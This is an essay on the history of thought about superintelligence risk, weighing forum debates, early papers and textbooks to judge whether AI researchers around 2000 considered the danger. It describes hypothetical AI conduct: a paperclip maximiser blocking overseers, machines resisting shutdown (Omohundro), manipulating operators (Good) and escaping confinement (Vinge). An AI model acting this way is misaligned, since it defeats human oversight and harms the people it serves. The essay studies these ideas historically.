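# Did AI researchers of the early 2000s consider the risks of superintelligence? What publications, private records and surveys show

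## What is being disputed, and what counts as attending to a risk?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. By the early 2000s, a few writers had argued that such a system could wipe out humanity without malice, by pursuing a goal that its designers had stated badly. People who write about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over whether AI researchers of the time considered this argument. Some say the field ignored it, while others say many researchers had thought about it and that their papers are a poor guide to their thinking.

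The answer affects how to interpret the field's silence about the argument, as well as who gets credit for the idea. The silence is no evidence that the argument is weak if hardly anyone competent had examined it, but if many had examined it and gone back to work, their silence looks more like a considered rejection, and a later reader has to ask why they rejected it.

### AI research around 2000

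Most AI researchers between 2000 and 2005 built systems for a single task, such as speech recognition, route planning or filtering junk mail. A program built for one of these tasks was of no use for the others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of thought about catastrophic risk from AI, treats training a separate model for each task as the norm until large language models arrived.

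In the 1950s, the field's founders had hoped to build a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). By 2000, it was awkward for researchers to admit to that ambition. Governments and companies had cut AI funding sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, both times after results fell well short of forecasts, and researchers had learned to promise less.

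A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, later reconstructed how a typical researcher might have justified not worrying. On this account, attempts at AGI had failed, and researchers and their funders had learned from the failures, so nobody was trying any more. The attempts had also fallen so far short that even a surprise advance would leave decades to reconsider. If danger starts at 10 on some scale of achievement, the best general systems had reached 2 or 3, and an unexpected jump to 5 would still be harmless. The commenter was guessing at other people's reasons, and the numbers are invented. But the position is coherent, and a researcher who held it would have had a view about the risk and no particular reason to write a paper on it.

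Most sustained discussion of superintelligence took place outside university AI departments, much of it on mailing lists such as Extropians, which enthusiasts for radical technological change had started in 1991. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first set out to build a safe superintelligence and later turned to studying the dangers. In 2005 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its research topics included existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

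This circle could look eccentric to outsiders, even to someone worried about human survival. The astronomer Martin Rees, who published a book on threats to human survival in 2003, placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence, at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden recounts. He compared the expectations of such people to belief in the Rapture. But part of the circle's thinking was orthodox. Its members reasoned about machines as rational agents that act to maximise expected value, a model that AI researchers at large were adopting in the same years.

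### The paperclip example

In 2003 Bostrom published what became the standard illustration of the risk. Someone gives a superintelligent system the arbitrary, harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system ranks plans by how many paperclips each would yield. Running one factory well would yield millions, but turning the whole Earth, inhabitants included, into a paperclip factory would yield vastly more, so that plan ranks higher. Plans that also keep human overseers from interfering rank higher still, because overseers who noticed would try to stop production. The system does exactly what its designers asked, without hating anyone, but the designers left everything else they cared about out of the goal.

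The disaster requires both a misspecified objective and superintelligent optimisation. A misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what the machine's designers wanted. Superintelligent optimisation is the pursuit of a fixed objective by a system far better than humans at finding ways to achieve it. Programmers often misstate goals in ordinary software, and they correct them when the output looks wrong. In Bostrom's scenario, the designers can't correct the goal because the system has foreseen the attempt and blocked it.

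Burden sets out Bostrom's later argument that asking the system for less could still lead to disaster. Suppose the goal is to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, since a component may have failed. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that a million paperclips exist, and score the outcome 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. The expected score is then p. Another count might raise p from 0.9999 to 0.99999. Because nothing else affects the score, this gain of 0.00009 justifies the count however much land or energy it uses and however many lives are lost. The same comparison favours the next count and the one after it, until the best-ranked plan is to convert the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Designers could penalise resource use or limit recounts, but each change restates the goal and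 may leave a new gap.

Researchers had reasonable grounds to doubt the paperclip example. It assumes a machine that maximises an expected score, and Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave like that. It also assumes that a machine could far surpass its makers. The usual reason for thinking so came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid series of improvements. A researcher who doubted that such a series would ever start could know the example well and not worry about it.

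This danger is separate from others that people associate with AI. Job loss requires only machines that do particular tasks cheaply. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a machine that obeys. Robots in films turn on their makers out of resentment or a wish to rule, whereas the paperclip system has no attitude to humans. A researcher could write at length about unemployment or autonomous weapons without considering the paperclip problem, so concern about one is not evidence of attention to the other. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter separated them in a set of lecture slides, putting unemployment and the abuse of AI tools on one slide and the possible end of the human race on the next.

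### One visionary or many researchers

The strongest claims of neglect come from people who followed Yudkowsky early on. One of them wrote in a 2022 forum discussion that when Yudkowsky started in the 1990s, he was almost the only person who took the danger seriously, and that today's AI safety organisations would not exist without him. By this account, AI researchers of the 1990s had not grasped that a highly capable machine could have any goal, or that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and protect itself. Even on SL4, a mailing list devoted to superintelligence and similar prospects, many members replied that an advanced AI would become friendly on its own, as if human morality applied to every mind.

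The writer is a partisan recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and began reading Yudkowsky only in about 2003, so the part about the 1990s is not first-hand. The memory of SL4 is more specific and deserves more weight, but it does not quite describe neglect, because someone who replies that any AI will be friendly has considered the question, even if the answer is perhaps a bad one.

The picture of a lone discoverer can also serve as a reason to dismiss the risk. In about 2012 a software developer, whom other users address as Dmytry, posted a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. (The date is approximate. One comment under the post mentions as recent a debate with Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Karnofsky’s *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* belongs to 2012.) Dmytry thought it wildly improbable that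 the key insights about a real doomsday would come from a single visionary who had done little before that anyone could grade. His reasoning is a piece of probability theory, and in symbols it runs:

odds of danger after the observation = odds before × P(lone visionary, if the danger is real) ÷ P(lone visionary, if it is not)

Capable people tend to notice real dangers, so a lone visionary is unlikely if the danger is real. The probability is higher if the danger is imaginary, because imaginary doomsdays often attract lone prophets. If the two probabilities were, for illustration, 1 per cent and 20 per cent, observing a lone visionary would divide the odds of danger by twenty. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether there was in fact a lone visionary.

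A commenter whom others call Carl said there was not, and that Dmytry had "a mistaken picture of the intellectual history". He named computer scientists, roboticists and mathematicians who had discussed machines eclipsing humanity or had worked on the problem: Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Vinge, Good, Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Kevin Warwick and Stephen Omohundro. Carl wrote that Yudkowsky had spent more time on the subject than any of them and had reached more idiosyncratic conclusions, but that the basic ideas had occurred independently to many people, including experts.

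Carl is almost certainly Carl Shulman. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* (begun in 2017) lists his LessWrong posts from 2009 to 2013 and his papers for the Singularity Institute from 2010. His denial of the heroic version is more credible because an associate of the institute had no motive to belittle Yudkowsky, its founder, although he did have a motive to show that respected scientists shared the institute's worry.

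Muehlhauser (2012), then the Singularity Institute's executive director, reached a similar conclusion in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by compiling a timeline of early ideas. He found that the ideas had passed from person to person over many decades, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men", and told a reader he hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". The timeline is good evidence against a single origin. It is rather poor evidence about ordinary researchers, because it stops at 1993 and, of its thirteen dated entries, four rest wholly or partly on novels and plays and another three on I. J. Good alone.

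Carl also claimed that Bostrom, not Yudkowsky, originated the concept of Friendly AI, the early-2000s name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans. That claim does not hold up as he put it. Burden credits Yudkowsky with the definition and the first framework for building such a system, and Muehlhauser lists Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* under 2001. The underlying idea is older than either man's work. Muehlhauser quotes Good as saying in 1959 that, once machines could design better machines, the most important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

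Carl's version has some support, though. In a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent system should choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that a system could be highly intelligent and have no motive to act morally. Although the name and programme of Friendly AI were Yudkowsky's, Bostrom therefore seems to have held one of the premises that make it a problem before Yudkowsky did.

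### Five meanings of attending to a risk

Much of this argument depends on what writers mean when they say that researchers "ignored", "knew about", "cared about" or "dismissed" the risk, and readers interpret these words differently. It helps to separate five meanings, because the evidence for each is different in kind.

| Meaning | What is true of the researcher | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
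| Heard of | Has met the idea in a book, a film or a conversation | Almost any contact with the idea |
| Considered | Has spent some thought on whether the argument works | Letters, notes, recollections, a reply to particular steps |
| Stated | Has expressed a view, for or against | A dated paper, talk, interview or message |
| Took seriously | Gives the risk enough weight, as a harm, to affect judgements or plans | A stated probability, a warning, a change of course |
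| Worked on | Has put research time into it | Papers, grants, a project |

Doing one of these does not imply doing the others. A researcher may consider the argument over lunch, find a flaw in it and never mention it again, leaving no record for historians to find. Another may give a journalist an opinion about killer machines without having thought about the question. A third may take the risk seriously but do no work on it, for lack of money or because they don't know where to begin. Even working on superintelligence does not guarantee the rest. The exchange with Bostrom shows that in 1998 Yudkowsky was ready to let the machine choose its own values.

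The table includes the phrase "as a harm" to distinguish considering the outcome from wanting to prevent it. Carl remarked that many AI researchers accepted the rough picture of machines displacing humanity and approved of it because they thought the machines would be worthy successors. These researchers had considered the outcome, often stated it in print, and may even have expected it, but they did not regard it as something to prevent. It would be odd to say either that they took the risk seriously or that they ignored the subject. They also often pictured humans losing a competition with machines, which is a different route to extinction from a badly stated goal.

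*Considered* is the hardest of the five to apply, because one has to say which argument the researcher considered. Ben Goertzel, for example, was an AI researcher trying to build AGI. His *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) distinguished the modest claim that AGI is a potential existential risk from the institute's much stronger claim that building an AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He rejected the stronger claim. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the topic, but reported that he could not find a clear logical argument for the claim anywhere and had to construct one himself.

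The institute partly agreed with Karnofsky's critique. Its executive director read a draft and commented that the complaints in it were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". If that was the state of the argument in 2012, researchers in 2003 had even less to go on. They could consider the paperclip example or Good's intelligence explosion, but hardly a finished case for near-certain catastrophe. Anyone who says they ignored the argument has to specify a version that was available to them.

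People also disagree about who had considered which arguments. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long debated Yudkowsky, asked why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not accept his main claims. Hanson took for granted that experts had considered the arguments and rejected them. A reply from Yudkowsky's side rejected that premise and asserted that most people agree once they see the claims worked out precisely. According to a later summary of his own account, Karnofsky had assumed that the experts had strong replies to the argument and weren't bothering to publish them, but found on moving to San Francisco that they had not begun to think about it. His account is limited to the people he met in the 2010s, but it is still a direct report that people can hear of the risk without considering it.

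### What each side was counting

On LessWrong, another commenter asked Carl what fraction of all AI researchers and computer scientists his names made up. The commenter thought they were a handful of people with few practical achievements, whom most AI researchers would consider dreamers. Carl had been talking about who *stated* the idea, while the commenter wanted to know how many researchers, or what share of them, *took it seriously*. Eight names are enough to refute Dmytry's picture of a lone visionary, but not to establish a proportion. A further participant defended three of the eight, Good, Schmidhuber and Warwick, on their merits. Good had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, and statisticians still use the Good–Turing estimator to estimate the probability of things not yet observed. Schmidhuber had done important work on neural networks. The same participant then conceded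 that researchers with such concerns were probably a small percentage of the field.

Carl's list also extends past the early 2000s. He was writing in about 2012 about anyone who had published on the subject by then. Omohundro's best-known paper on it, for example, appeared in 2008. Anyone who uses the list as evidence about 2003 has to check when each person on it published.

One reader found the selection strange and proposed Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had said on British television that superintelligent machines would soon surpass humans and might, with luck, keep them as pets. Carl answered that he had chosen people with written publications, and that counting oral statements would bring in many more. The second claim, which goes beyond papers, books and textbooks, is plausible, but he gave no names or numbers to support it. A television remark also shows less than a paper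 does, since we can tell that Fredkin stated a view but not how long he had thought about it.

The sharpest dispute was over Hutter, whom Dmytry suspected Carl of misrepresenting. Carl produced a passage in which Hutter describes an expanding population of computers that competes with outsiders for resources and ends or converts their existence. Someone else found a lecture slide where Hutter wrote that the success of AI "might mean the end of the human race", with references to Good and Vinge. Dmytry granted that this showed awareness, but said that just about every AI researcher had seen *The Terminator* and that the evidence did not show Hutter thought the outcome likely.

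He was right that the word "might" leaves open how seriously Hutter took the danger. His point about the film is weaker. Anyone who had seen it had heard of hostile machines, but a researcher could watch it without coming across the idea that an obedient machine with a badly chosen goal is dangerous. Hutter had cited Good and Vinge, not the film.

By the end, the two had little left to disagree about. Carl explained that he had wanted to separate taking AI risk seriously from accepting Yudkowsky's claims, and to reject the notion that the ideas had come out of nowhere. He added that the researchers he had cited would put the odds of catastrophe much lower than Yudkowsky did, as would he and most people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Dmytry called that fair enough and said he had been criticizing the extreme view. Neither had given a figure for how many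 AI researchers had ever considered the risk.

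## What had AI researchers published about the risk by the mid-2000s?

By 2005, more than a dozen authors had stated, in print or on air, that machines might one day end human control of the world. Some expected machines to replace humanity, either by outcompeting it or by inheriting the Earth from it. Others feared an intelligence explosion too fast for the makers to keep control. A smaller group described a powerful machine pursuing an objective that its makers had stated badly, which is the danger in the paperclip example and the one in dispute.

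In its short history of the subject, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) separates two early warnings that later lists tend to treat as one. It credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with raising the difficulty of matching a machine's purpose to what people want, and I. J. Good with adding the threat of rapid self-improvement.

### Machines that replace humanity

Alan Turing's best-known statement on the subject was *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's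 remarks on intelligent machines, notes that he led up to the forecast by discussing intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs. He did not suggest that anyone would give the machines a wrong goal.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the forecast most fully, and he approved of it. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) in which Moravec concedes that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", since even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition. He wanted to build them anyway, reasoning that a culture that stands still will eventually meet a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster it cannot survive. Because larger disasters are rarer, he argued, a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

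The reasoning is sound as mathematics. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the chance of destruction in successive centuries. The chance of lasting for ever is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

If the risk stays at, say, 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving every century shrinks towards zero. If growth halves the risk each century, from 1 per cent to 0.5 and then 0.25, the risks add up to 2 per cent and the chance of surviving them all is about 98 per cent. But this is the culture's chance of survival, and Moravec was content for machines to carry the culture on without us.

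Moravec's *Robot* (1999) went further. According to a bookseller's description quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and regarded them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. In terms of the five meanings, Moravec had considered the outcome and stated it at book length, but he did not take it seriously as a harm.

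Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a similar forecast but did not welcome it. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than humans would dominate humans for the same reason. He wrote the book for the general public, and many of his colleagues thought him a showman.

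Three years later, in April 2000, the warning reached a much larger audience when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read Moravec and was alarmed by the future Moravec looked forward to. He grouped intelligent robots with engineered organisms and molecular machines because all of them might copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or malicious act could spread without limit. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. Joy was an eminent programmer but not an AI researcher. After his essay, anyone who followed technology news would have found it hard to avoid hearing that machines might displace humanity.

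In all these forecasts, humans lose because the machines are more capable. The forecasts don't depend on the goals the designers chose, so a researcher could have read them all without encountering the problem of a misspecified objective.

### An explosion that escapes control

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most later writers date it to 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than its makers, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

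The condition about docility is easy to overlook because it comes at the end of a sentence in a long technical essay. Most of the essay's section headings concern meaning, memory and how groups of brain cells might store them. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, a forecast that Vinge quoted in 1993.

Muehlhauser reproduces Good's 1970 answer to people who proposed to keep a hand on the power switch. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators and advise that they be well paid. It could choose older men who did not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. He also wanted somebody to found an association to study the matter,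 and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a short wiki article, pedrochaves says that no such discussion took place.

Good was a statistician who wrote about how to build intelligent machines, and people could reasonably disagree about whether he was an AI researcher. Ray Solomonoff clearly was one. He attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name, and he invented a general theory of prediction that Marcus Hutter later built on. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he laid out a series of milestones, ending with machines many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, and asked how fast progress would go once machines did the research.

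A simple version of the arithmetic shows why Solomonoff spoke of an "infinity point". Suppose machines do all the research, and their combined ability takes four years to double. The doubled workforce needs only two years for the next doubling, then one year, then six months. The series 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to eight years, so there is no limit to the number of doublings within that time. No physical process could complete the series, but people could lose track of events early on. Solomonoff worried chiefly about the shock to society of receiving generations' worth of discoveries at once. pedrochaves considers his view close to that of Jack Schwartz, another computer scientist of the 1980s, who thought that changes on this scale could overwhelm humanity. Such a shock is a risk of superintelligence, but even a machine with perfectly chosen goals might cause it.

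Vernor Vinge, who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, was more alarmed than Solomonoff. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A slightly changed version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Burden notes that Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

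Vinge argued that locking the machine up would not work. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house, with only a narrow channel to masters who think a million times more slowly. Each minute of the masters' time would give the prisoner nearly two years to plan. Given enough years, Vinge thought, the prisoner would find helpful advice that would also let it escape. The argument depends on the prisoner wanting to get out, and explaining why a machine would want that requires some account of its objective.

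### Badly stated objectives

The oldest clear account of a misspecified objective in this record appears in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the widely read journal *Science*. Wiener adapted the paper from a lecture he had given to American scientists in December 1959. He was professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

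Wiener pointed out that after ten to twenty hours of practice, a checkers program could beat the man who had written it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener took this as proof that a machine can escape its maker's effective control without being more intelligent overall. It only has to act faster than people can understand what it is doing, because criticism after the event is no use.

Wiener then asked what would happen if such a machine learned to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would wipe out humanity. Its programmers would have to train it on a war game with rules for scoring victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he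 learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that people who could not interfere with a machine in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This matches the paperclip example in most respects and came forty-three years earlier. Wiener's machines take the objective literally, and their owners find out too late. But Wiener does not describe a machine that foresees its owner's attempt to intervene and prevents it. The factory owner fails to stop the factory because he is slow and badly informed, and a better gauge would have let him stop it in time.

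Within months, the AI researcher Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the most famous of the checkers programs, published a reply in *Science* under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Samuel insisted that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. That is a fair answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it does little to answer the bottle factory example, in which a machine without a will ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. The exchange shows that at least one leading researcher had considered a version of the argument and rejected it in print four decades before the period in dispute.

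Marvin Minsky came closer to the modern argument than any other AI researcher of the twentieth century, in his afterword to the 1984 edition of *True Names* (Vinge, 1981), a science-fiction story about a mysterious power within a computer network. Minsky had helped to found the AI laboratory at MIT, and his standing in the field was as high as anyone's.

The afterword predicts that people will stop writing programs step by step and will instead tell machines what they want. In his "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue, Minsky expected this to bring three dangers. The more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they risk finding out too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. People also deceive themselves when they suppose that their wishes are clear and they only need to express them better. The "ultimate risk" would come with goal-achieving programs that increase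 their own powers. Minsky wrote that the slightest accident of careless design would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

Minsky (1984), *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, contains both halves of the argument, a misread goal and a machine that outgrows its makers, in a text by one of the field's founders. According to a note on the online copy, Minsky revised the text considerably for the web, so the wording of the printed version may differ. Few people would have looked for a professional warning in the afterword to a fantasy about computer hackers.

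A decade later, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington treated misspecified objectives as a research problem. Their paper *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), presented at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), dealt with software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer. Such an agent looks for any sequence of actions that reaches its goal. An agent told to free disk space may find that the quickest plan is to delete files the user wanted to keep, because its goal is only to free space.

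Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction to go with a goal. *Dont-disturb* specifies a condition that the plan must not violate, and *restore* specifies something that the agent may change but must put back afterwards. A planner can check a plan against both before acting. Neither instruction protects a condition that nobody thought to list. In the terms of the five meanings, Weld and Etzioni *worked on* misspecified objectives. They did not work on superintelligent optimisation, and their agents could not have resisted correction.

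### From Friendly AI to the paperclip

People working outside university AI departments published descriptions of the full risk between 2001 and 2003. Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who specialised in visualising scientific data. His *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001) appeared in *Computer Graphics*, the newsletter of a society for graphics specialists. It proposed that designers should make such machines learn to increase human happiness, a goal that Yudkowsky later attacked as badly specified. Critch and Russell put Hibbard's article first among this century's examinations of the threat from superintelligent machines.

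In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work by its founder, Yudkowsky (2001). He set strict requirements for Friendly AI. A design could not depend on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the machine improved, and designers should assume that they could not restrain the machine by force. He wrote that "the future of humanity" was at stake.

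One passage is surprising given Yudkowsky's later reputation. He imagined a sceptic who objects to any short definition of friendliness by describing an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. The example has all the parts of the paperclip story, but Yudkowsky raised it in order to answer it. He pointed out that everybody in the audience can see that the behaviour is unfriendly, so people must have some internal machinery for judging friendliness. An AI that fully understood this machinery, he argued, might need no awkward compromises in its design. He added that he would later treat scenarios of this type as mostly anthropomorphic.

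The answer has a gap, because a machine could understand what people would call unfriendly and still have a goal that gives their opinion no weight. Yudkowsky knew that building the understanding into the goal was the hard part, and he devoted most of the work to designs for doing so. But in 2001 he, the most committed writer on the subject, treated the central example as an objection that good engineering might remove. Nobody had made a settled case for despair, so researchers of the time can hardly have ignored one.

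Some people in AI read the work. Its opening page quotes Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. The frequently asked questions at the end came out of years of mailing-list discussion. But the institute published the work itself, without the peer review that a journal would have required.

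The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the sceptic's example as a warning. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he listed a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might end. Its makers might mistake a subgoal for the final goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The article came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, founded by transhumanists, who advocate using technology to improve humans. The paperclip version followed in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An AI researcher who read only AI journals and proceedings would have seen neither paper.

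People trying to build AGI first gave the argument a real hearing in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. Stephen Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, presented *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that, without special precautions, a robot whose only goal was to play good chess would resist being switched off.

As Burden summarises Omohundro's argument, a system can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself. For similar reasons it will tend to improve itself, behave rationally, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources. The argument applies to nearly any goal that leaves out what people care about, whereas the earlier examples had seemed to depend on somebody choosing a silly goal. But it came too late for researchers in 2003 to have read it,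 and the audience in Memphis had chosen to attend a conference about AGI, which most of the field avoided.

### Two editions of a textbook

A student of AI around 2000 was more likely to own Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* than to have read any of these texts. The book had become the standard textbook soon after its first edition in 1995. According to Alexander, 1,200 universities were using it by 2015.

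The 1995 edition ends with a short section on the question "What if we do succeed?", which was unusual for a technical book. But it has no section devoted to the risks of AI, and a reader could finish it without learning how success might go wrong.

Russell and Norvig wrote a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI for the second edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 2003. It covers job losses, changes in leisure, the loss of people's sense of being unique, threats to privacy, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable and, finally, the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. Under that last heading, they discussed Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and expressed some doubt about whether exponential progress would continue. They first discussed the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective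 as a separate topic in the third edition, in 2010, when they could cite Omohundro.

From 2003, students could find human extinction discussed in the book their lecturers had assigned. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI researchers had never heard of such a risk, but weaker evidence that they considered it. The section comes more than nine hundred pages into the book, in a chapter on philosophy, and a lecturer short of time could easily leave it out. In the 2003 edition, the section also covered chiefly the intelligence explosion, so even a diligent student might not have learned why an obedient machine could be dangerous.

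Marcus Hutter's lecture slide, which Dmytry and Carl had argued about on LessWrong, was probably a summary of Russell and Norvig's textbook for his students. The slide's wording and references, and the slide on unemployment before it, all match the 2003 edition. If so, the slide dates from between 2003 and about 2012, when the LessWrong discussion cited it. That range is too wide for the slide to show what Hutter thought in the early 2000s, but it does show that at least one lecturer passed the textbook's warning on to a class.

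### How large a share of the field?

The authors differ in whether they did AI research, and in which parts of the disputed risk they described.

| Author | AI researcher? | Machine far beyond humans? | Badly stated goal? | Attitude to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Yes, before the field had a name | Yes | No | Hard to tell |
| Wiener, 1960 | No | No | Yes | Feared it |
| Good, 1965 and 1970 | Borderline | Yes | In part | Hopeful, on conditions |
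| Minsky, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Feared it |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Yes | Yes | No | Expected upheaval |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1999 | Yes | Yes | No | Welcomed it |
| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes | No | Feared it |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes | Proposed a remedy |
| Warwick, 1997 | Yes | Yes | No | Feared it |
| Joy, 2000 | No | Yes | No | Feared it |
| Hibbard, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Proposed a remedy |
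| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Outside academia | Yes | Yes | Proposed a remedy |
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | Feared it |
| Russell and Norvig, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | Listed it as a risk |

Minsky is the only academic AI researcher with a yes in all three columns. The table includes eight AI researchers who published from 1984 onwards: Minsky, Solomonoff, Moravec, Weld, Etzioni, Warwick, Russell and Norvig.

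What share of the field these eight people made up depends on whom one counts as an AI researcher. If 5,000 people worldwide were regularly publishing AI research in the early 2000s, eight would be 0.16 per cent of them. If there were 2,000, eight would be 0.4 per cent. The list is surely incomplete, but even if it misses nine out of every ten authors, the full total would be 80, which is 1.6 per cent of 5,000 or 4 per cent of 2,000.

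A count of papers gives a similar result. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the AAAI conference and the two main machine-learning conferences together published very roughly 3,000 papers between 2000 and 2005. None of these papers is in the table. If the table missed 30 papers about the risk from these conferences, they would make up about 1 per cent of the total.

These are rough estimates. A bibliometric count could improve on them, but it would be laborious because the authors had no shared vocabulary to search for. Good wrote of ultraintelligent machines, Vinge of the singularity, Hibbard of super-intelligent machines and Wiener of purpose. According to Burden, the terms became more standardised only during the 2000s, as online communities and research centres formed. A search for "superintelligence" in the 1994 AAAI proceedings would miss Weld and Etzioni's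 paper, and a search for "safety" would return many papers about factory robots.

Even if these numbers are far off, the share of AI researchers who had published anything about the risk would still be a few per cent or less. Others may have considered the risk without writing about it, so the share who had considered it could be far higher.

### Alexander's list of concerned researchers

By May 2015, several articles in magazines and on at least one blog had claimed that real AI researchers did not worry about superintelligence. Alexander complained that they all quoted the same few sceptics, and replied that month with his own list. He listed only people who had made several strong statements about a singularity in the near future, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. They also had to be of high standing, such as full professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists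 at large companies.

He found twelve researchers: Russell, David McAllester, Moravec, Shane Legg, Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton, Andrew Davison, Turing and Good. The list achieves his immediate purpose, which was to show that established researchers, and not only outsiders and cranks, took the subject seriously. Sutton had co-written the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and McAllester's work had influenced the design of Deep Blue.

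Alexander's quotations are much weaker evidence about the early 2000s. Only three of the twelve people, Turing, Good and Moravec, are clearly quoted from texts written before 2006. Turing died in 1954, and Good's passage dates from the 1960s. Davison, who worked on robot vision in London, dated his own interest in the singularity to 2006. Legg's statement comes from a 2008 dissertation, and Sutton's from a conference talk in the 2010s. Alexander did not use the 2003 textbook, which would have been better evidence for the period than most of what he quoted.

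The entry rule also includes people who were not worried. Expecting the singularity soon was enough, so Moravec qualifies although he looked forward to it. Alexander also misattributed Turing's remark, which came from the radio talk, to a different work, *Can Digital Machines Think?* He ended Good's passage just before the condition about docility, which makes a warning look like a boast about the last invention.

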